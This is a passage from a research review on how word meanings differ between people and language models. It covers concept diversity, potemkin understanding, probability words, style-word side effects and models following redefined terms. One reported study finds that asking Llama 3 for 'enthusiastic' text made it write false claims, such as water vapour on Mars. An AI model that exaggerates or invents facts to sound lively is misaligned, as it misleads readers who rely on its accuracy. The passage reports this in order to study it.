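Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each one a word from a list of ten animals or ten politicians. Someone given "finch" answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. The nine other animals form 36 pairs, and everyone saw each pair twice. People also guessed, for every answer, how many out of 100 others would agree with them.

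People repeated their own answers 88 per cent of the time, so they were not clicking at random. Agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. This figure needs some care. If a share p of people choose the whale, two of them will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is never below one half. Yet the averages for some words were as low as 33 per cent, so they cannot be simple counts of matching answers and probably come from a stricter measure.

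Better evidence comes from sorting people into groups. Everyone might have the same concept of a finch and merely answer carelessly some of the time. To test this, Marti and colleagues used a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar answers, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Before taking any answers into account, the method gives a division of n people into groups of sizes x₁, …, xₖ the probability

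P = (x₁ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

For three people, that is 1/3 for a single group, 1/6 for each of the three ways of separating one person from the other two, and 1/6 for three groups of one. The method therefore starts out weighted towards few groups. It adds another only if the answers differ more than carelessness would explain. Marti and colleagues set the level of carelessness to match the 88 per cent.

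With about 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", produced similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have disagreed about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

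Neither experiment tested whether people apply "seal" to different animals. Someone who thinks a penguin is more like a whale than a chicken, because it swims, will still pick out the penguins at a zoo. The differences are in conceptual role and can leave a word's extension unchanged. Sometimes people disagree about the extension too, as when the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes.

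People were mostly unaware of these differences. They tended to predict that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true share was near zero or near 80 per cent. Even when almost nobody else gave their answer, most people believed they were in the majority. The user who never asked what her agent meant by "old" wrongly assumed that they agreed, as people also do with each other.

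### Personal definitions

Similarity questions force people to choose between a researcher's options. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, let people use their own words. They asked 125 people to define a plant, a flower, a rose, clothing, a jacket, a blazer, a game, a board game and chess, in 100 to 150 characters each. A neural network then turned every definition into an embedding, and Durstewitz and Buehler measured the cosine between each pair of people's definitions of the same word. Their "sharedness" score for a word is

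S = 1 − average of (1 − cos θ) / 2

The score ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". These numbers look high partly because two texts with a cosine of zero would score 0.5. The average cosine was 0.57 for "plant" and 0.69 for "jacket". Two people's definitions of "plant" were thus slightly less alike, on average, than a definition of "rose" and a definition of "flower", which had an average cosine of 0.60.

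People can define a word differently and still understand it the same way. One person may call a plant a living thing that feeds on sunlight and another may call it something green that grows in soil, but both may still agree on which things in a garden are plants. Also, four fifths of the participants were not native English speakers, so some of the variety in their definitions may come from their command of the language.

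Durstewitz and Buehler therefore checked whether the definitions predicted anything else. Participants chose which of two descriptions, a tall oak in a wild forest or a small orchid in a pot, better matched their own idea of a plant. They chose the description closer to their own definition in 63.0 per cent of cases. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and participants repeated their own choices 89.3 per cent of the time. Another participant's definition predicted the choice in 60.6 per cent of cases. Embeddings of definitions therefore contain a little information about what a particular person understands by a word, but most of what they predict is common to everyone.

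### Scoring a model against the spread

Suppose ten of the user's colleagues look at the lease, and six say it is not old while four say it is. A test that treats the majority answer as correct would mark the agent wrong for calling the lease old, but it would also mark four competent speakers wrong. A fairer test compares how often the agent agrees with a colleague to how often two colleagues agree with each other. The agent agrees with four of the ten colleagues, or 40 per cent. Of the 45 possible pairs of colleagues, 21 agree, or 47 per cent. The agent therefore agrees with the colleagues only slightly less often than they agree with one another.

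An agent that said the lease was not old would agree with 60 per cent of the colleagues, more than they agree with each other. The same thing happens with embeddings. If people's responses have an average cosine of c with one another, a response at the centre of the group has an average cosine of √c with them, so a c of 0.64 gives 0.8. A model can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other by always giving the typical answer.

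Something like this seems to have happened when Durstewitz (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a companion paper also titled *Concept Representations in Vector Space*. Durstewitz asked the model for the first three words that came to mind for each of 25 sensitive words, such as "addiction" and "gender", repeating this 20 times per word, and compared the results with a large collection of people's associations. For 22 of the 25 words, the model's associations were closer to people's, on average, than people's were to each other. They were further away only for "suicide". However, the human responses were about 3.4 times as variable as the model's. Some of this difference is expected, because 20 answers from one model are more like 20 answers from one person than like answers from 20 people.

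Comparing a model's answers with the spread of human answers still does not show whether the model agrees with a particular user. If the user is one of the six colleagues who say the lease is not old, her agent's agreement with the other four does not help her.

### Whether training narrows the variety

Posttraining rewards the responses that raters prefer, which could push a model towards the typical answer. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this on five pairs of small open models. One model in each pair had additional training on preferences. To simulate a population, Murthy and colleagues made a model's output more random or told it to answer as, for instance, a person of a certain age, home town and occupation.

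In one task, people and models chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. They chose twice for each word, because random answers can look like variety. If one person picks green for "jealousy" both times and another picks red both times, they have different associations. If both pick colours at random, they differ just as much from each other but have no stable associations at all. For each word, the measure of variety was

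d = average over people of |D₁ − D₂| / √2

where D₁ is the distance between a person's own two colours and D₂ is the average distance between different people's colours. People scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference training reduced the score by about another half a point. The second task used Marti and colleagues' similarity questions. Here preference training reduced the estimated probability that a simulated population had more than one concept by about 8 percentage points, though a few models without it matched people.

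Both effects went in the expected direction, but the one on colours was small compared with the gap between models and people. The evidence about training on human preferences is also indirect. Only one pair involved training on people's ratings, and Murthy and colleagues had to exclude the model without that training because too many of its answers were unusable. The other four pairs involved ratings that AI systems had generated. Durstewitz found low variety again in the associations of Gemini, a larger and newer model, and suggests that preference training may explain it. But Durstewitz did not test Gemini without that training, so the cause is less certain than the low variety itself.

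### Defining a word and using it

A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by asking a few questions, because pupils go wrong in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a condition for testing models.

Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives 1 to every text it treats as valid and 0 to every other text. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

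if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Only someone who understands the concept can answer every question in S correctly. Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways.

| Interpretation | Definition: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 | Poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | valid | invalid |
| Middle line has eight syllables | invalid | invalid | valid |
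| Any three short lines | invalid | valid | valid |
| A model's | valid | valid | valid |

Among people, the definition question is a keystone by itself, since everyone who accepts the definition also judges both poems correctly. The model accepts the definition but misjudges the last poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Russian story. The possibility resembles Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus". A teacher can ignore quus because no pupil has ever learned it by mistake, but cannot assume that a model has made no such mistake.

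To find out how common such cases are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
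| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates in the first row differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error on yes-or-no questions, so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it did not.

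Errors like these could come from a different but stable meaning, or from no stable meaning. A person who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same models to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, which suggests that it applied the concepts inconsistently. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2 per cent, yet it misclassified about 24 per cent of the researchers' examples. Its errors look more like the result of a different but stable meaning, though its own examples may have been easier to classify.

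The experiment has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, and support this with examples of mistakes a person would not make. But plenty of students can recite the definition of an equilibrium in game theory and fail to find one. The labels for psychological biases also depended on experts' judgments of whether Reddit posts were examples. If experts disagree about such posts as much as ordinary people disagree about seals, some of the models' errors are just minority opinions. Failures at rhyme have another possible cause, because models process tokens and have little direct access to sounds.

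The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Whatever the rates, a good mark on an exam designed for people is evidence of understanding only if the mistakes the model could make are like those people make, and researchers have to check this for each new model.

### Words of probability

Many people say something is "likely" when they could have given a number. Words like this are convenient for research because both people and models can translate them into percentages.

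In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions described, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model answered ten times per expression with only a number, and ten times with a number and an explanation. Petridis and colleagues compared the answers with averages from a 1990 review of 20 studies of people.

On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and almost exactly matched people's estimates for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for models and 37 per cent for people. But people were divided over this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. Few may have meant 37 per cent, and a model that gives 51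 per cent agrees well with the second group.

Models were more consistent than people about opposites. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100, so people would estimate the chance of rain 15 points higher if told that dry weather is unlikely than if told that rain is likely. The models' averages add up to almost 96, which leaves a gap of about 4 points.

Petridis and colleagues also gave models a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word described. With GPT-5.5, the two numbers differed by 4.5 points on average. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points, and four small models did slightly worse. This test measures only whether a model is consistent with itself, so a model could pass it perfectly and still use every word differently from people.

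Some of the strangest numbers came from models that misunderstood the question. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 per cent, and its explanation was about how rarely the exact wording of the prompt would appear in ordinary text. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale. Without the explanations, a researcher could have concluded that these models had unusual meanings for the words. The general upward shift is harder to explain, because Petridis and colleagues used only one wording of the instructions in each condition and could not tell how much of the shift depended on it. People's own use of the words may also have changed since the older studies.

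Testing the words in isolation also leaves out much of how people understand them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious. For example, people told that a medical condition was "possible" thought it more likely for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. A model could match people on a list of words and still differ from them in a conversation about a diagnosis.

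Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, examined how models use these expressions in their own answers. They pooled human ratings of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. They then had models answer questions using such expressions, and calculated the set of scores for the expressions that best predicted which answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

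| Expression | People's rating | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's expressions of uncertainty do not match people's. But a low score can result from overconfidence. A weather forecaster whose "likely" comes true only 40 per cent of the time may mean the same thing by the word as everyone else and be bad at forecasting. The scores are also difficult to interpret as probabilities. All those published for GPT-4o are whole multiples of 1/31, from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are ranks or rescaled values. If so, the zero for "likely" means that the word had the lowest score on the list, not that every answer containing it was wrong.

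A difference in meaning changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold. Suppose someone is planning a garden party. A tent costs €700, and rain without a tent would cost €1,000. If p is the probability of rain, the tent is worth hiring when

1,000 × p > 700, or p > 0.7

Suppose an event organiser can hire a tent for €700, and rain without one would cost her €1,000. A model tells her that rain is likely. If she takes this to mean 65.5 per cent, the average human rating, her expected loss without a tent is €655 and she does not hire one. If the model uses "likely" for a probability of 80 per cent, and its forecast is good, the expected loss is really €800, so her decision costs her €100 on average. If the tent cost €500 or €900, she would make the same choice on either reading. Asking the model for a percentage would remove the ambiguity but not any error in the forecast.

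### Falsified definitions

Standards organisations publish official definitions of technical terms, so scoring a model against a single correct meaning is more reasonable for these terms than for a word like "likely", whose meaning no one has the authority to decide. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each.

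They made 2,678 of the false definitions by deleting a phrase. For example, the standard defines "demand paging" as a technique that moves pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them, and the false version leaves out "to main storage". They made the other 1,940 by substituting related words. In the definition of "ontology", "terms" became "relation" and "knowledge" became "aspects". They then asked models whether each definition, true or false, was correct.

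| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

Most models rejected nearly every definition, although Ejaz and colleagues had expected them to recognise the correct ones, which were probably in their training text, and to miss the subtle changes in the false ones. A model that rejected every definition would average 50 per cent. GPT-5.2's success with false definitions therefore means little, because without reasoning it also rejected 84 per cent of the correct ones.

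Ejaz and colleagues read 200 explanations from each model for clues to what went wrong. When most models rejected a correct definition, they usually cited a fault that wasn't there. In 62 per cent of the sampled rejections by GPT-5.2 with reasoning, however, the criticism was accurate but demanded more than the standard does. Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the other direction, by accepting false definitions. In 62 per cent of the sampled cases, its explanation showed some awareness of the problem, but it still judged the definition good enough.

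One of the terms was "standby redundancy", the use of spare parts that stay inactive until a primary part fails. The false version replaced the failure of a primary part with an unspecified failure. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted this version but mentioned the failure of the primary part in its explanation, so it had filled in the missing detail. This counts as an error on the test, although the explanation is good evidence that the model knew the term.

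The scores therefore depend partly on how strictly a model interprets the word "correct". Two engineers with the same knowledge could disagree about whether a shortened definition is false or just incomplete. No engineers took the test, so nobody knows how they would have scored. The definitions with substituted words are too easy to reject, because a phrase like "the logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects" sounds wrong even to someone who has never heard of an ontology. All but one of the models rejected at least 95 per cent of them.

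The wording of the question may also have affected the results. Ejaz and colleagues used a single prompt, and the published version has a space for the definition but no separate space for the term. If they did not insert the term along with the definition, the models had to infer the term from its definition, which would help explain why so many rejected correct definitions. Repeating the test with the term stated, and asking what each definition lacks instead of whether it is correct, would show how much of the result comes from a lack of knowledge of the terms.

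Ejaz and colleagues recommend defining important terms in the prompt. This helps only if the model keeps to those definitions, even when they differ from the words' usual meanings.

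## What a word makes a model do, and whether a user can redefine it

A user who asks for an "enthusiastic" article expects lively prose, not false claims. If she asks the model what "enthusiastic" means, it will probably give a sensible definition, but the definition won't tell her how the word will change the article. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, use "operational semantics" to mean how a word in a prompt changes a model's output. A definition can fail to predict this change because a model can define a word well but act on it badly, as in the "potemkin understanding" that Mancoridis and colleagues described. Much of the enthusiastic writing on the internet is advertising, for example, so a model could learn to exaggerate whenever it writes enthusiastically and still define the word correctly.

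### The thesaurus error detector

Jones and colleagues wanted to find surprising effects without reading thousands of articles. They started with 132 words and phrases that people might use to shape a text, which can be paired in 17,292 ways to ask for one quality and check for another. Their method, the thesaurus error detector, predicts from the model's internal calculations which words have similar effects, then flags predictions that conflict with what people expect.

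Suppose x is the prompt "Write an article about cats", and o is the article that the model writes when the prompt also contains the word "enthusiastic". The method calculates how the plain prompt would have to change, inside the model, to make the enthusiastic article more probable:

v = ∇ₑ log P(o | x)

Here e is the embedding of the first token in the user's prompt, and the gradient ∇ₑ points in the direction in which a small change to e raises the log probability fastest. Jones and colleagues averaged this gradient over 100 prompts on different topics, so that it would reflect the word "enthusiastic" rather than the topic of any one prompt, such as cats.

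They then measured the cosine between the vectors for each pair of words. For Llama 3 8B, one of the two models they tested, they counted two words as similar if the cosine was at least 0.98 and as dissimilar if it was below −0.5. For Mistral 7B, the limits were 0.93 and −0.1. They ignored pairs in between.

Ten human annotators judged whether asking for one quality in a text should be expected to make the text show another. Three people judged each pair of qualities, and a judgment counted only if all three agreed. The annotators saw only the pairs that the model's vectors had classed as similar or dissimilar, which saved money.

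The two thesauruses can clash in two ways. If two words have similar vectors but people don't expect them to go together, the method predicts an unexpected side effect, such as an insulting text when the user asked for a light-hearted one. If the vectors are dissimilar but people do expect the words to go together, it predicts an inadequate update, such as a "thorough" report that is no more detailed than usual.

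Finally, Jones and colleagues tested the predictions on real outputs. They took up to about 30 clashes of each kind and had the model respond to 100 prompts with and without the word. GPT-4 judged which version showed more of the other quality. As a baseline, they did the same with pairs chosen from the human judgments alone. These are the results for side effects when the models wrote articles, memos and similar texts:

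| Model | Pairs chosen by | Average success | Pairs that succeeded at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | detector | 79.7% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | baseline | 48.1% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | detector | 66.5% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | baseline | 36.6% | 10% |

Jones and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of Llama 3's flagged pairs reached 90 per cent, against none for the baseline. Their introduction presents this as a result about steering, which means using a word to shape a new text. But according to their detailed results, it comes from a separate task in which the model edited its own answers to ethical questions and a language model stood in for the human annotators. Inadequate updates were harder to predict. In steering, the flagged pairs succeeded less than a third of the time on average, still well above the baseline.

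The most striking side effect was that asking Llama 3 for an "enthusiastic" text made it more dishonest. In one article about the James Webb Space Telescope, the model claimed that the telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, a possible sign of life. GPT-4 compared pairs of texts and judged the enthusiastic version more dishonest in 97 per cent of comparisons. A slight exaggeration would be enough for that verdict, so the figure is not the share of texts that contained lies. GPT-4 was a reasonable judge, since it agreed with three human annotators in 97 per cent of the cases where they agreed with one another.

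The study compared the models with people's expectations, not with people's writing. A copywriter asked for an enthusiastic article might exaggerate too. If so, the model would be responding to the word much as copywriters do, and the annotators would have underestimated how much enthusiasm reduces accuracy. The article would be unreliable either way, but only a comparison with human writers could show whether the model's understanding of the word is unusual.

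### Style words in newer models

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are small, and current models are far more capable. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, ran a similar test on eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They took 13 words that researchers often put in chatbots' instructions, such as "friendly", "expert" and "helpful". Each model answered the same messages with and without an instruction to be, for instance, friendly. Another model then judged which answer was more professional, more helpful and so on. Cho and colleagues kept the answers to similar lengths because the judge might otherwise rate a longer answer as more expert.

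In everyday conversation, the most noticeable side effect for six of the eight models was that asking for a friendly answer made it less professional. With Gemma 4 31B, the friendly answer was more professional in only 16 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no effect. Across all pairs of different words, the average shift was 16.6 percentage points. The similarity of the two words' embeddings explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in these effects. Similarity could not have explained all the variation, because it is the same whichever word comes first, while the effects depended on which word was requested. Asking for a helpful answer made it more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing answer made it less helpful.

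The simplest remedy was to name both qualities, as in "friendly but professional". This brought the neglected quality to the desired side of 50 per cent in 14 of 16 cases, but it weakened the originally requested quality by an average of 13.5 points. Three remedies that altered the model's internal activity or its training weakened that quality more.

These effects are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than Llama 3's dishonesty. Cho and colleagues identified side effects by comparing them with how similar the words were, not with what people expect, and many people would expect a friendly email to be less formal. Their word list did not include "dishonest" or a similar word. They also used the cheaper versions of OpenAI's and Google's models, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Their study therefore shows that words still have wide side effects in newer models, but not that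 the strongest models have effects as surprising as those Jones and colleagues found.

A word can change what an agent does as well as how it writes. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how far one model raised a numerical setting when the instruction contained words such as "slightly" and "somewhat". The model tended to compress the differences between such words. English speakers may do the same, so the result does not show a gap between the model and its users unless people given the same task respond differently.

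### Learning a new word

Neologism learning trains a new word to produce a chosen effect, whereas the detector finds the effect of a familiar word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, Google's small model. They attached the request "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, to 700 questions, and paired each question with answers of the desired kind, such as single-sentence answers. They then trained only the new word's embedding, to make those answers more probable than the model's usual ones. Anything the model learned about single-sentence answers from this training was therefore in that embedding.

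Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model for ten synonyms of the word. Nothing in the training had described or defined the word. Some of the model's suggestions, such as "absence" and "no", were odd but understandable. Another, "lack", seemed to have little to do with answering in one sentence.

To test whether "lack" had the same effect as the new word, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer". The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that human readers would think unrelated to another but that produces similar behaviour in models.

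They measured such effects by how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples a word closes:

share of gap closed = (result − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)

The single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65 per cent, of the gap. The trained word closed 98 per cent. In a more systematic test, the model suggested "statement", which closed 86 per cent, and "record", which closed none.

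Hewitt and colleagues did not ask any people for a "lack" answer. A person given this strange request might guess that the answer should leave things out, and might also write a short one. People would not have predicted the effect of "lack", but it is less certain that only machines treat it as a request for brevity.

For other trained words, the synonyms were often poor guides to behaviour. One synonym for the long-answer word was "detailed", but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter. The synonyms for the flattering-answer word included "unrivaled" and "unique", and those for the wrong-answer word included "small" and "tiny". These synonyms may partly reflect where training began, because Hewitt and colleagues started the embeddings of both words from the embedding of "single", and several of the synonyms are closer to "single" than to flattery or error.

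Longer descriptions worked better. The model answered twelve questions about each new word, and Gemini condensed the answers into an instruction. On average, these instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 92 per cent for the trained words and 25 per cent for the model's first synonyms. But an instruction can have the right effect without having the right meaning. The instruction for wrong answers included replying with a random word or a string of characters. It produced more errors than the training examples contained, but hardly anyone would describe such replies as giving a wrong answer.

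In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the training on Mistral 7B with one word for short answers and one for answers suited to children. The model's synonyms were ones a person might choose, including "brief" and "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. The model also made up words, such as "poornessily", when asked to describe the children's word. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, since the model had seen it only in questions.

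Researchers can also use the method to name qualities that people have no word for. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when asked with the new word, and 28 per cent when given five examples instead. People can use this word without knowing what the answers have in common, so it is a possible route to what Cappelen and Dever call alien content.

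### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

Most users cannot train new words into a model, but they can tell it how they are using a word. Early models were bad at following these definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task in which the model must give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462. The right answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to answer 3, and in more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance.

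The strongest models now have little trouble with simple redefinitions. In November 2026, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave newer models 1,244 questions from this task. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 per cent.

Redefining a symbol in the middle of a calculation can be harder. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) describes a problem in Boolean algebra, where AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The prompt defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. If the new definition covers any two symbols written side by side, the result is

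(A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1

because either A or A′ must be true. Versions of GPT and Gemini answered B, which is correct only if AB keeps its usual meaning. The stipulation is not perfectly clear, because someone might apply it to AB and leave A′B alone. But the answer would then be A + B, so the models were wrong on either interpretation.

Even when a model follows a stipulated definition, the word's old meaning can still affect the probabilities it assigns. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop task from psychology, in which people find it hard to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". Wang compared the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", then repeated the test with a neutral word such as "class" in place of "doctor". For Gemma 2 2B, "forest"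 was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" with the neutral words, but only about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor". The model would have given the right answer in both cases. All 11 small open models that Wang tested showed this interference on average. Since people show it in the original task, it is not a sign that a model has failed to understand the definition.

A user can also undo a redefinition by accident. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested Qwen2.5-14B on 870 pairs of words. For example, a model told that "letter" means "mouse" should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". On average, such instructions raised the substitute word's probability from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered the natural word's from 18 to 2. A single ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as "The mouse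 eats crumbs", made the natural word more probable than the substitute again, as did a sentence that used "mouse" where "letter" belonged. Without a redefinition, such sentences had almost no effect.

This is not always a mistake. Someone who says that "letter" means "mouse" hasn't forbidden the word "mouse", and a person who then hears her use "mouse" in its ordinary sense might conclude that she has abandoned the new definition. Qwen2.5-14B is also a small model by current standards. But the result suggests a risk for the user with the folder. If she tells a weak agent that "old" means "replaced by something newer" and later mentions "the old lease on the office" because the lease is eight years old, the agent may go back to judging files by their age.

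### Four meanings of "not"

Redefining "doctor" as "forest" requires a model to substitute one word for another. Redefining a logical word is more demanding, because the new meaning can change which conclusions follow from a whole set of rules. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues tested this with "not" in *Not What You Meant* in September 2026.

Suppose an agent keeps a backup copy only if a rule tells it to, and it has two rules: keep copy A if you do not keep copy B, and keep copy B if you do not keep copy A. The two consistent outcomes are keeping only A and keeping only B. Now suppose there are three copies, and the rules are to keep A if you do not keep B, B if you do not keep C, and C if you do not keep A. No outcome is consistent. Keeping A rules out C, so the agent must keep B, which rules out A. Deleting A leads to a contradiction in the same way. Whether the agent keeps A depends on how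 one reads "not".

| Reading | How it decides whether A is kept | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | A is not kept if every attempt to prove that it is kept fails | never finishes | never finishes |
| Well-founded | A may be kept, not kept or undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Credulous | A is kept in at least one consistent outcome | yes | no |
| Sceptical | A is kept in every consistent outcome | yes only if both outcomes keep it, so no | yes, because there are no outcomes to the contrary |

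Logicians have developed all four readings, and none is the only correct meaning of "not". Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, some with such loops and some without, and used logic software to find the right answer under each reading. They translated the rules into English and asked six models about every set five times, once with each reading stated and once with none.

| Model | Credulous | Sceptical | Well-founded | Procedural |
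|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |

When o4-mini made mistakes on the well-founded reading, it mostly recognised that a loop was undefined but then treated it as false. The three open models at the bottom of the table changed their answers in more than half of the cases when the same rules were put in a different order. Some of their correct answers were also lucky. On 30 sets of rules with no consistent outcome, two of these models gave the right sceptical answer, "yes", 23 and 25 times. When asked the same questions under the credulous reading, they gave the right answer, "no", only 3 and 2 times. They had probably followed the rules to a "yes"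 without noticing the loop.

When no reading was stated, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers as each other on all 120 sets. They answered yes or no only if at least one consistent outcome existed and all such outcomes agreed, and otherwise answered that the result could not be determined. This policy is cautious but matches none of the four readings, so a user who has one in mind needs to state it. The perfect scores come from artificial rules of a fixed size, and longer or messier rules could still cause errors.

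Models seem to follow stipulated meanings better when they have time to reason. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) tested five models on modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". The principle that what is necessary is true holds for the laws of physics but not for the rules of an office, which people sometimes break. The study paired questions that contained the same formula but stipulated different meanings, and a model had to get both right. When the models answered immediately, four of them succeeded on between 2.5 and 25 per cent of pairs, and Anthropic's Sonnet succeeded on 65 per cent. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 4.4 to 88.1 per cent.

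### When the definition is missing

A stipulation can only help if the model sees it. Wu and Xiao give the example of a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit at the end. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor need not report the use of a similar name that is not on the list, but nothing in the clause itself suggests that the word has a narrow meaning.

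To measure how often such words mislead models, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote multiple-choice questions that depended on them. These are the error rates when the models did not see the definitions:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
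| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Familiar words caused more errors than invented ones, probably because a model is more likely to look for clues to a word's meaning when it doesn't know the word. Definitions written from the source cut the overall error rate from 28.5 to 2.9 per cent for DeepSeek and from 18.2 to 1.8 per cent for GPT-6-astra. Asking DeepSeek to write its own definition first barely helped, because it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

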